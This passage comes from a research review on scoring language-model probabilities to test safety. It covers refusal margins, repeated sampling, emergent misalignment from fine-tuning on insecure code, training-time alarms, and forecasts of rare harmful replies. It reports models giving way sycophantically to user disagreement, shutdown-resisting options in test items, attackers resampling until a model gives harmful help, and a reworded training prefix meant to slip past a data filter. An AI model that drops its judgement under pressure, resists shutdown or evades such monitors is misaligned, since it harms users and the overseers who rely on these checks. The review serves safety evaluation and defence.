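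Another option is to score partway through the model's thinking. Ri and colleagues cut chains of thought off at 20% of their length and sampled eight final replies from each. The replies mostly agreed, with an average variance below 0.2 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. This is reassuring for predicting the usual outcome, but a variance of 0.2 is about what a model would produce if one reply in 20 went the other way, which is a high rate for a serious harm.

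Early scores are less reliable on hard questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and read the probabilities of the four answer letters. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the early letter scores predicted the final answer well. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, their predictions started near chance and improved gradually as the models reasoned. A blatant request for a weapon may resemble a recall question, while a task whose harm becomes apparent only after several steps may be closer to GPQA. If so, early margins would be least informative on the cases that are hardest to test by other means.

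*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures the answer probabilities after each tenth of the chain of thought, which at least shows when the probabilities settle. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), five reasoning models produced 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer, so measuring halfway through would often save computation and still be accurate.

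Training can also change how much a model relies on its reasoning, which makes scores from different versions hard to compare. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compares a medical model before and after training on another model's chains of thought. Before reasoning, the original version gave an average probability of 0.75 to the answer it eventually chose, and the trained version gave 0.64. A tester who tracked that number could mistake greater reliance on reasoning for a weaker preference.

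### Where the mismatches come from

Scoring only one wording of a refusal can make a model look less safe than it is. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even when either would be a correct answer, and the same happens with different wordings of a refusal. Suppose a model has ten ways to decline a request, each with a probability of 6%, and one way to leak a secret, with a probability of 15%. It refuses four times as often as it leaks. But if the tester compares only one of the refusals with the leak, the margin is −0.9 nats, which suggests an unsafe model. Adding up the probabilities of all ten refusals gives a margin of +1.4 nats.

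This can also cause false alarms during training. If a model learns to vary the wording of its refusals, the probability of any one stock refusal falls, and so does the margin, even though the model refuses as often as before.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a simple check for whether the competition could change which option scores highest. It cannot if the total probability of all unscored texts is smaller than the gap between the top two scored options. With letters at 70% and 25%, the unscored 5% is much smaller than the 45-point gap, so the top option would stay the same. In the refusal example, 79% of the probability is unscored and the gap is nine points, so the competition could reverse the sign of the margin. The check covers only the sign, and the size of the margin can still be wrong.

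**Preferences for letters and positions.** Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, rotated the options of each question so that every option appeared once at every letter. One question asks what type of energy a radiator gives off. The small model Phi-3-mini chose A in all four orders, so it was right only when "heat" was at A. In the other three orders, "heat" got 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability given to the options, and the option at A got the rest. If a safety test always put the safe option at A, a model with this habit would appear to behave well.

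One remedy is to ask each question twice, with the options in one order and then in reverse, and multiply each option's two probabilities. Ok and colleagues found that this reduced the number of questions whose answers changed with the order by about a third. However, the share of questions with a consistently wrong answer rose by 6.2 percentage points, while accuracy rose by only 2.8.

Written answers often depend less on the order of the options than letter scores do. In *Look at the Text*, Gemma's letter scores varied more than its written answers when the order changed (an entropy of 0.87 bits against 0.56). The two varied equally for the Mistral model, whose replies usually did start with a letter.

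Llama 2 starts its replies with a space token, and Gemma usually starts by repeating "Answer:", so first-token scores are taken before the reply indicates an answer. Scoring the second or third token instead helped only slightly.

The token "I", which marks refusals well in Llama-3.1-8B, can also begin "I'd be happy to help" in another model. Longer word lists cause other errors. Park and colleagues use 26 refusal entries, including "policy" and "illegal", and 21 compliance entries, including "First" and "Next". A reply that begins "First, this is illegal" matches both lists. Park and colleagues also break phrases into tokens, some of which are digits or word fragments that occur in many kinds of harmless text. They try to correct for this by comparing each score with scores on harmless prompts.

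The wording of the prompt can change which answer a model scores highest. Wang and colleagues showed some models an example of the answer format that ended in "Answer: C". With that example, the largest Llama 2 model gave C the highest score on about 85% of the survey questions, compared with 32% under an instruction without an example. Its written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

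Averaging a model's probabilities over several wordings of a prompt improves them. The vision-language models that Weng and colleagues tested were overconfident on a typical single prompt, with average confidence 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points above accuracy. The mean of 15 wordings gave better probabilities than the best single wording in 13 of 14 comparisons. Averaging three wordings gave 60% of the improvement, which is a reasonable compromise if each query costs money.

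Yes-or-no questions introduce their own bias, even with recent frontier models. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked models whether an action in a short story was wrong, and separately whether it was acceptable. A consistent model would answer yes to exactly one of these questions. When a user pushed back, the models shifted towards "no", even though "no" means opposite things for the two questions. A tester who used only one wording would mistake part of this shift for a change of moral judgement.

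### Narrow margins and unstable answers

Despite these problems, margins are good at identifying which answers are fragile. Ok and colleagues tested this with 41 open models on 12 benchmarks. They measured the probability gap between the top two letters with the options in their original order, then checked whether rotating the options changed which one the model chose. The typical AUC was 0.848, meaning that if you pick one question whose answer changed and one whose answer stayed the same, the first has the smaller gap about 85% of the time.

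The margin separated unstable answers from consistently right ones with an AUC of 0.877, but from consistently wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.697. Part of its success therefore reflects how easy the model finds the question. The experiment used letter scores to determine both the margin and the answers, so it is evidence about how robust a scored choice is, not about what the model would write.

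Huang and Zhang studied sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user's opinion, in the written replies of eleven closed models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model judged 240 short moral stories 21 times. The share of replies on each side shows how close a story is to that model's decision boundary, much as a margin would. Huang and Zhang then replayed the model's answer with and without a user's disagreement after it, and compared the results.

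A story counted as near the boundary if at least four of the 21 replies were in the minority, which corresponds to a margin of at most 1.4 nats in either direction. On those stories, a user's fairly confident opinion changed the answer far more often than on stories where all 21 replies agreed. The difference averaged 40 percentage points across ten of the models. For Claude Sonnet 5, the opinion raised the rate of changed answers by 92 points near the boundary and by 17.5 points where the replies had been unanimous.

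A narrow margin has two limits as a warning signal. Claude Opus 5 didn't give way even near its boundary, so a narrow margin is not enough to cause a failure. Because most stories were far from the boundary, the unanimous ones still accounted for about half of the effect in the three models that the opinion moved most. A tester who examined only narrow-margin items would find the most fragile answers but miss about half of the sycophancy in those models.

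Scores can also be less noisy than generated answers. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3.1 8B to adopt different personas and tested it on MMLU. The standard deviation of its accuracy averaged 0.013 when they scored the options and 0.020 when the model generated an answer. But consistent scores can still measure the wrong thing, as the letter scores of the early Llama models did.

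### Repeated sampling as a graded measure

Refusals are less stable than a single pass-or-fail result suggests. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four open models, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. The table shows the share of requests whose label changed at least once.

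| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 | All 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Some of these changes are minor, and some come from the judge's inconsistency. On average, 24.9% of requests changed label, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial help as safe, and 17.8% when he counted it as unsafe. At least 9 of the 81 changes for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0 occurred because the judge gave different labels to identical text.

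The instability still matters because an attacker can ask again. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, at least one reply gave full help. For half of those 454, an attacker would need about two attempts on average to get full help.

A tester without log-probabilities can use this instability to estimate the margin between all safe and all unsafe replies. If p is the share of unsafe replies in n runs of a prompt, the estimate is ln((1 − p)/p). It weights every phrasing and chain of thought by how often the model produces it, so it avoids most of the mismatches above. It still depends on the judge and the wording of the prompt.

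The disadvantage is the cost. The standard error of the estimate is roughly 1/√(np(1 − p)), which grows quickly as failures become rare. The number of replies needed to bring it down to 0.5 nats is:

| True margin | Failure rate | Replies needed per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 50% | 16 |
| 2 nats | 12% | 38 |
| 4 nats | 1.8% | about 230 |
| 6 nats | 0.25% | about 1,600 |

Small samples are therefore useful mainly near the decision boundary. Huang and Zhang note that even when 21 replies all agree, the minority probability could be as high as 13%, and the margin as low as 1.9 nats. Their whole study took about 760,000 replays.

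Larsen recommends at least three replies per prompt, or ten for decisions about deployment. For Llama 3.1 8B, one reply matched the majority label of all 20 replies 92.5% of the time, three matched it 95.1% of the time, and ten 97.8%. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement because the smaller samples came from the same 20 replies. More importantly, the share of unsafe replies is a better measure of rare harms than the majority label, which counts a request as refused even if it gets 19 refusals and one set of working instructions.

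Teacher forcing saves the most samples on prompts where the model almost never fails, but its scores on those prompts are also the hardest to check against the replies the model writes. A tester with access to log-probabilities can still check the scores where failures are common, by sampling a few dozen replies to each narrow-margin prompt and comparing the observed failure rate with the rate the margin implies. If the two rates disagree, as they did for the Ouro models, there is little reason to trust the margin on prompts where no failure has yet appeared.

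## Training experiments that tracked margins and behaviour together

Margins are most likely to give early warning during training, because each step changes the weights only slightly and a developer can score every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). Most of the relevant experiments use fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset.

A signal that moves during training can be leading, coincident or unspecific. A leading signal crosses its alarm level before the unsafe behaviour appears. A coincident signal crosses it at about the same time, which is still useful if scoring takes fewer resources than judging replies. An unspecific signal also crosses it in runs where no unsafe behaviour appears, so its alarms are weak evidence of danger, however early they come. To find out which kind a margin is, researchers have to measure margins and behaviour at the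 same checkpoints, and repeat the measurements on a similar run that stays safe.

### Matched answers to unrelated questions

The most detailed margin measurements come from research on emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The educational version is a good control for testing a warning signal because its training text is nearly identical but should do much less harm.

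Nadaf repeated both kinds of fine-tuning on the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Each margin compared two fixed answers to the same question. Nadaf sampled 96 answers per question from three models that other researchers had made misaligned by training them on bad medical, risky financial and dangerous sports advice. A judge model scored the answers. Nadaf then paired a coherent misaligned answer with a coherent aligned one, choosing the pair with the largest gap in scores among those that differed in length by at most 96 tokens. This gave 195 pairs for 75 questions. The misaligned answers had an average alignment score of 10 out of 100, and the aligned answers averaged 91.

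Both answers in a pair came from the same three models. If the aligned answers had come from the original model, the margin would partly have measured writing style, and any fine-tuning that changed the style would have changed the margin. Nadaf loosened the length limit after limits of 16 and then 32 tokens excluded the most clearly misaligned answers, which tended to be long. An extra 96 tokens can change a whole-sequence margin by dozens of nats, but this matters less when a tester compares the same pair at two checkpoints.

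Nadaf gives three reasons for relying on the margin instead of the judged rate. First, the judge's scores are coarse. In a set of 2,100 answers, more than four fifths scored either 20 or 30, which fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. Second, a margin has a gradient, the direction of weight change that raises it fastest, while a count of judged answers does not. Third, the judged rates did not separate insecure code from its educational twin. This is a weak reason to prefer the margin, since the two models may have behaved alike.

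### A forecast from the first step

The signs below are the reverse of Nadaf's, so a positive margin means safe. Before fine-tuning, the margin averaged +79 nats across the pairs and ranged from −133 to +328.

The forecast uses only this original model. With Adam, a standard training method, the first step moves every weight by almost exactly the same amount, either up or down, so its direction depends only on the signs of the gradient. If L is the training loss and M is the margin, the direction u and the predicted change in margin per unit step are

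u = −sign(∇L)

predicted change = ∇M · u

The dot product is negative when the step moves probability towards the misaligned answer. Nadaf calculated it for every pair, averaged the results for each of the 75 questions, and then fine-tuned the model three times on each dataset to measure how far the margins actually moved.

| Training step | Insecure code: average fall in margin | Insecure code: correlation with forecast | Educational code: average fall in margin | Educational code: correlation with forecast |
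|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 37.4 nats | 0.80 | 34.5 nats | 0.77 |
| 100 | 38.7 nats | 0.79 | 34.8 nats | 0.78 |
| 375 | 39.5 nats | 0.79 | 35.0 nats | 0.78 |

For insecure code, about 95% of the margin's eventual fall had happened by step 20, in the first twentieth of the run. A developer who saw only these results might conclude that the margin gives excellent early warning.

### Why the forecast is not an early warning

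An alarm level of 30 nats would have flagged the control run as well. Its margin had fallen by 34.5 nats by step 20, and at the end the two runs' margins differed by only 4.5 nats.

Nadaf found that the forecast for one dataset predicted the margin changes under the other nearly as well, so the correlations don't help to tell the datasets apart either. The forecast mostly identifies questions whose margins move easily under any fine-tuning, and is little help in judging whether a particular dataset is dangerous.

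Nadaf also compared first training steps on several other kinds of text. In the table, the cosine measures how closely each step points in the direction that lowers the safety margin fastest. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an unrelated direction.

| First step calculated from | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.000003 |
| Insecure code with educational framing | 0.0179 |
| Secure code | 0.0184 |
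| Insecure code | 0.0194 |
| Ordinary chat with aligned answers | 0.0235 |
| Insecure code with the match between prompts and answers destroyed | 0.0317 |

Every kind of real text lowered the margin, and harmless chat lowered it more than insecure code did. The complete weight changes of the three published misaligned models scored only 0.003 to 0.004. An alarm based on this number would respond more strongly to ordinary chat than to weight changes that had made models misaligned.

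Training on insecure code lowered the margin slightly more than training on its educational counterpart. The drop was larger on 52 of the 75 questions (p ≈ 0.0001), by an average of about 7% of the drop common to both. Detecting this difference required a matched harmless version of the training data, which a company fine-tuning a model on a customer's files wouldn't normally have.

The judged answers do not show that the margin ranked the two datasets correctly. Nadaf sampled 400 answers per model to the eight questions used by Betley and colleagues. The original model gave no misaligned answers, and training on the educational version led to more of them (4.5% to 8.0%) than training on insecure code (1.8% to 5.2%). This reversal of the margin's ranking could be noise, because three of the eight questions never produced a misaligned answer and one question dominated the results for every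 model. Nadaf reports these rates only for the original and finished models, not for the checkpoints in between, so they cannot show whether the margin changed before behaviour did.

The size of the margin was also a poor guide to the failure rate. After fine-tuning, the average margin was still around +40 nats. If the two answers in a pair had been the only options, a typical misaligned answer would have been practically impossible, yet the models gave misaligned answers several percent of the time. These were different from the misaligned answers Nadaf scored.

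Another of Nadaf's experiments gives even less support for using the margin as a warning signal. It compared a mixture of harmful data from four domains with a harmless mixture of the same size and spread.

| Training data | Answers judged misaligned | Rise in log-probability of the scored misaligned answers | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful mixture | 26.9% | 128 nats | about 44 nats |
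| Harmless mixture | 1.0% | 115 nats | about 38 nats |

These two models are easy to tell apart by counting judged answers. Their margins differ by 6.3 nats, with an interval of 1.3 to 11.3, which is statistically detectable but small compared with the fall that both mixtures caused. The scored aligned answers also became more probable, by about 84 nats under the harmful mixture. Nadaf has not identified the cause, but one possibility is that both kinds of answer came from fine-tuned models, and further fine-tuning tends to move a model towards their style whether or not the data are harmful.

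Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned the same Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to restore good behaviour, and the second round of risky advice no longer caused misalignment. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round could misalign the model again. Any comparison of margins between a harmful and a harmless run also needs matched lengths, because a difference in length could move the margins by itself.

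They also tested a different kind of signal, a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment. A turn appeared around step 200 of the initial risky phase but not in the later phases. Turns did not consistently track misaligned behaviour.

### Refusals that collapse within a few steps

A margin between refusing and complying is more specific when training data teach the model to comply with harmful requests. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the logit of "Sure" from the logit of "I" at the start of replies to harmful requests. It fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful examples and tracked both this score and the attack success rate.

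The score began to fall when attack success began to rise, so it gave no advance warning. Before fine-tuning, "I" was the most probable opening for all or most of the harmful requests. "Sure" had replaced it within 10 to 15 steps in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and within 20 to 25 steps in Llama-2-7B. Even a slightly earlier drop in the score would have left little time to act.

Under the threshold model, an average margin may give no earlier warning than a count of failures. Some requests start with margins closer to zero than others, so the first of them can fail as soon as the average starts to drop. The two measures also overlap, so some agreement was to be expected. Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list of refusals that includes "I cannot" and "I can't".

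The score passed a small test for false alarms. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on a single harmful example made it drop sharply, while fine-tuning on a harmless one left it fairly stable. The score did better than Nadaf's margin, although one pair of examples can't establish a false-alarm rate.

The same score worked better for predicting which data would do harm. Before training, Hu and colleagues calculated how an update on each training example would change the score on one held-out harmful request. This is close to Nadaf's first-step calculation, but Hu and colleagues used the results to remove the most damaging examples and then tested the fine-tuned model's behaviour.

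| Added to 1,000 dialogue summaries | Attack success with no filter | With OpenAI's content filter | With the gradient filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 openly harmful examples | 98% | 75% | 1% |
| 100 examples teaching obedience, with no openly harmful content | 75% | 29% | 1% |

These results are good evidence that the gradient of a margin can identify dangerous data in advance. Nadaf's result probably differs because the margins measure different things. Training a model to obey harmful requests directly affects its tendency to refuse them, while training it on insecure code is only indirectly connected to its long answers about unrelated subjects. The filter also depends on starting from a safe model. When Hu and colleagues calculated the scores on a model already trained on harmful data, the separation between harmful and harmless examples collapsed.

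An attacker might try to evade a score based on two words by starting every harmful training reply with "I can help with this." When Hu and colleagues tested this, the logit of "Sure" still rose during fine-tuning, and the filter cut attack success from 100% to 7%.

### Changes too small to appear in writing

Probabilities can change greatly without changing what the model writes. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on one model before any fine-tuning, using 658 pairs of harmless prompts, each with an original and a reworded version. For each prompt, it measured the probability of the refusal "I can't fulfill that request." When the model wrote replies, it did not refuse any of the reworded prompts.

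| Text scored | Average log-probability, original prompt | Average log-probability, reworded prompt | Pairs in which it rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | −11.6 | −1.4 | 96.5% |
| "I can't" | −22.3 | −5.9 | 100% |
| Whole refusal | −24.5 | −8.4 | 99.7% |

The 16-nat rise means the whole refusal became about ten million times more likely. Even after that rise, its log-probability of −8.4 is a probability of only about 0.02%, so it isn't surprising that this sentence never appeared. Counting written refusals would not have shown the change.

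At higher values, the scores did track visible refusals. In a separate test, *Safety Offset Learning* compared four sets of 100 prompts. As the average log-probability of the refusal rose from −1.19 to −0.26 nats per token, the share of prompts the model refused rose from 6% to 88%.

This shows that the score is sensitive, but not that it gives early warning. The experiment compares prompts rather than training steps, and the scores track the log-probability of a single refusal without subtracting that of a compliant reply. An independent warning signal would also have to rise without anyone optimising it, but the researchers chose the rewordings to raise this score, so its rise confirms that their method worked.

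### The same average with different weak points

An average over many questions can stay steady while the questions on which a model is vulnerable change. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) examined 741 checkpoints from 30 training sequences, including several versions of the open model OLMo-3.

In each trial, the model read a short moral story, and Huang and Cai inserted a verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable" as if the model had given it. A user then disagreed or made a neutral remark, and Huang and Cai measured the probabilities of the two verdicts in the model's next answer. They calculated the average effect of disagreement and an item map, which records the effect for each of 240 stories.

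The item maps use log-odds instead of probabilities. Suppose a user's objection reduces the model's margin for keeping its verdict by 2 nats. If the model had a 50% chance of abandoning the verdict, the chance rises to 88%, but if it had a 1% chance, it rises only to 7%. On the probability scale, the model looks insensitive to the objection in the second case, even though the objection reduced the margin by the same amount in both.

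One checkpoint's map predicted another's better on the log-odds scale than on the probability scale. For the released Instruct version of OLMo-3 7B, a checkpoint from the preceding training stage removed 92% of the remaining prediction error on the log-odds scale and 76% on the probability scale. For the Think version, the figures were 91% and 71%. The remaining error is what is left after accounting for how the model answers without pressure. The maps of released models that shared a base were also reproducible when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

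The average effect of disagreement appeared long before the final map did. In OLMo-3 7B, disagreement made the model more likely to abandon a verdict than a neutral remark did, and this gap grew from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps of a change in the pretraining data. But maps from pretraining reduced the error in predicting the released model's map by at most 15%. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example replies, the reduction was 53% for the Instruct version and 89% for Think. A developer who picked out the weakest stories at the end of pretraining would mostly have picked ones that were not the weakest in the released model.

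The scored probabilities were much more useful when taken from the training stage just before release. For Tülu-3 70B, another open model, Huang and Cai selected the 20% of stories on which disagreement changed the final model's written answers most. They selected another 20% in the same way using scores from the preceding stage, and 90% of those stories were also in the first group. The overlap was 50% using scores from a different model built on the same base, and would be 20% by chance. This shows that scores can identify stories on which a later model's written answers will be easily changed, but it doesn't show that the scores shift before the written answers do. The earlier checkpoint may already have been changing its written answers on the same stories, in which case sampling its replies would have found them too.

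### A margin that grew while accuracy fell

Some training methods increase a margin directly. Direct preference optimisation, for example, trains a model on pairs of replies, one chosen and one rejected, to favour the chosen reply more than it did at the start. The training margin measures progress on those pairs, so a developer might take a larger margin as a sign of a better model.

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, tested this assumption in eight training runs of a 4-billion-parameter model, using three capability tasks with questions about company filings. The margin rose to about 7 in Yuan's units, equivalent to 14 nats per token.

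| Task | Change in accuracy | Change in log-probability of correct answers, per token |
|---|---|---|
| Extract details from a filing | −0.55 points | −0.15 nats |
| Write a structured tool call | −3.5 points | −1.04 nats |
| Sort a query into one of five categories | −30 points | −1.47 nats |

The training margin didn't track performance. More than 96% of its growth came from the rejected replies becoming less probable, while the probability of the chosen replies barely changed. Most of the damage to the sorting task occurred while the margin rose from 1 to 3, and later growth did proportionately less harm.

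Log-probabilities of the tasks' own correct answers were more informative. They fell most on the task that lost the most accuracy and least on the task that lost the least. But the relationship was far from linear. Accuracy dropped 3.5 points on a task where the log-probability fell by 1.04 nats per token, and 30 points on one where it fell by 1.47. The equivalent for safety testing would be to score replies to the safety questions themselves rather than rely on a margin from the training data.

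Yuan also found a false alarm in the pass rate. Midway through training, accuracy on the extraction task was 62% under strict matching but 99% after correcting for harmless changes of format, such as "1" in place of "Item 1". Margins depended on the model's numerical precision. The training margin of about 7 came from a model stored at 4-bit precision, but the same training gave a margin of only about 3 at 16-bit. A developer who changed the precision between checkpoints could trigger an alarm without any change in training.

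### Reporting misses, false alarms and lead time

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked a warning signal and behaviour together during training, which most margin studies have not done. Their alarm uses activations, the numbers passed between a model's layers, instead of log-probabilities. They found directions in the activations that correspond to seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. At each checkpoint they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activations had moved along each direction. A statistical model used these seven measurements to predict the share of misaligned answers, and the alarm went off if the prediction exceeded 6%.

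The alarm was calibrated on four datasets and tested on 468 checkpoints from three others. The tests covered 36 training runs on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Based on judged answers, 217 of the checkpoints were above the 6% level and 251 were at or below it.

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed (95% interval) | Safe checkpoints flagged (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 4, or 1.8% (0.4–3.6%) | 5, or 2.0% (0.4–4.4%) |
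| Single "evil" direction | 8, or 3.7% (0–9.9%) | 64, or 25.5% (11.8–42.0%) |
| Total size of activation change | 52, or 24.0% (12.2–38.9%) | 5, or 2.0% (0.4–4.6%) |
| Training loss | 102, or 47.0% (31.7–65.8%) | 40, or 15.9% (12.1–20.1%) |

The "evil" direction flags nearly every dangerous checkpoint but also a quarter of the safe ones, while the total activation change flags fewer safe checkpoints but misses more dangerous ones. Nghiem and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling whole runs, because neighbouring checkpoints from one run are not independent evidence. They did not include a log-probability margin in the comparison, so we don't know how one would have ranked.

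The results in the top row come from the best of three statistical models. The other two, using the same seven traits, flagged 11.6% and 21.1% of safe checkpoints. A margin study should disclose such choices too, since a researcher can try many wordings, pairs and alarm levels and report whichever performed best.

Even this accurate alarm usually gave no advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it went off before the judged rate crossed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in sixteen, and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps and the median was zero, though checkpoints were ten steps apart, so a lead that fell between two checkpoints would not have shown up. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend using the alarm, which takes few resources, to decide when to run a full behavioural test.

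Their false alarms also show why results for whole runs matter. All five came from runs that later became dangerous, so a developer might have welcomed them as early warnings. None came from the 12 runs that stayed below 6%, but with so few safe runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22%. All 12 also used the same dataset of number sequences, so they test only a narrow range of harmless training.

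In a further experiment, Nghiem and colleagues ran the kind of matched control that Nadaf's margin had failed. They fine-tuned the models on dangerous answers to questions about extreme sports, and separately on harmless answers to the same questions. In two of the four models, the harmless training moved the activations 65% and 72% as far as the dangerous training did. The alarm still flagged only 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones, so it appears to detect something more specific than how far the activations moved.

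Developers also need to know how common dangerous checkpoints will be in practice, because that affects how many alarms are correct. In the main test, 46% of checkpoints were dangerous and about 98% of alarms were correct. If only 1% of checkpoints were dangerous, the same error rates would give about two false alarms for every correct one.

An alarm calibrated in one setting may fail in another. When Nghiem and colleagues applied the alarm without recalibration to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint. Recalibrating it on that model's data reduced the misses to 16.4%. The original alarm missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when fine-tuning updated all of a model's weights instead of a small added set. It also failed on models that were already misaligned before fine-tuning, and recalibration did not restore a comparable balance between misses and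 false alarms.

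## Forecasting failures not yet observed

Nghiem and colleagues could calibrate their alarm because a judge had already labelled many misaligned answers. A developer about to release a model may have no failures to calibrate on. If the model passes all 1,000 queries in a test, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 0.3%, which still allows up to about 3,000 failures in a million queries. With a graded score, the developer can learn something about untried queries from the test queries that came closest to failing.

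### Extrapolating from the most dangerous test queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turned this idea into a numerical forecast. They start with a query's elicitation probability p, the chance that one sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour. When p is small, −ln p is almost the same as the margin between all safe replies and all unsafe ones. They then forecast how far the smallest margin shrinks as the number of queries grows.

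They convert each probability into a score, which is higher for more dangerous queries:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory says that, under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws tends towards one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel distribution. The logarithm of the share S of queries above a given score then falls in a straight line at the upper end:

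ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the level that one query in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n and solve for the score, then convert it back to a probability:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

The argument for a Gumbel tail is an analogy with training, where a model's loss falls predictably with more computation. Keeping the worst of a growing number of queries is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy makes the straight line plausible but doesn't prove it, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

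Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries, and the fitted line puts −ln p at 12 for the top 1% of queries and at 9 for the top 0.1%. With these invented numbers, a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −24.5, and each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by 0.75.

| Number of queries | −ln p at the top 1/n level | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.0 | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 (the test) | 9.0 | 0.012% |
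| 10,000 | 6.8 | 0.12% |
| 100,000 | 5.1 | 0.63% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.8 | 2.2% |

The developer would almost certainly see no failures in the test, yet the forecast is that a million queries would include one that fails about once in 45 attempts. The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the fit. If the top 0.1% level were 9.5 instead of 9, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 0.63% to 0.26%.

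### Three kinds of risk and the size of the errors

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. It measures how effective the best attack would be.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once, or 1 − Π(1 − p).

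In the example, the worst-query risk at 100,000 queries is 0.63%, and about one query in 210,000 has an elicitation probability above 1%. If the line held for the whole distribution, the aggregate risk would be about 9% at 100,000 queries and 60% at a million.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most tests, they used teacher forcing to score one fixed harmful sentence, or one key word within it. In a separate experiment, they used 100,000 system prompts to give a model different roles, then had it answer multiple-choice questions that each included one misaligned option, such as resisting a shutdown. For the baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores (equivalently, a log-normal one to −ln p), so it extrapolated from average queries instead of the most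 dangerous ones.

The table shows the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Fit to the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, key word | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned option | 0.06 | 0.12 |
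| Behaviour frequency, misaligned option | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The tail fit is clearly more accurate than the baseline, especially for behaviour frequency, where the baseline's forecasts for key words got worse as the test grew from 100 to 1,000 queries. This suggests that the baseline's distribution has the wrong shape. But the tail fit's average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

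The tail fit's errors were mostly overestimates of risk. It underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. A perfect estimate of the top 1/n level would fall below the actual maximum about 63% of the time. The tail fit's rate is well below that, so its fitted lines tend to be too high.

As the Ouro models showed, the score of a fixed sentence can be a poor guide to what a model writes. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller check with sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting any reply that contained the key word. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst test query would remain the worst. When the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the test and above 50% in the larger set, the forecast exceeded 50% three times out of four. A developer would also need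 to know how often the forecast exceeds 50% when no query in the larger set does.

This check is the best evidence that the method applies to real behaviour, but it covers an easier range, with at most 10,000 queries and failures common enough to count in 100 to 500 replies.

### Sampling from a less safe copy

Wu and Hilton studied a narrower question in earlier work. They used deterministic decoding, so a model always gives the same output to the same prompt, and estimated how often prompts from a specified distribution would produce one particular token. The randomness therefore comes from the choice of prompt, whereas an elicitation probability describes how replies to a single prompt vary.

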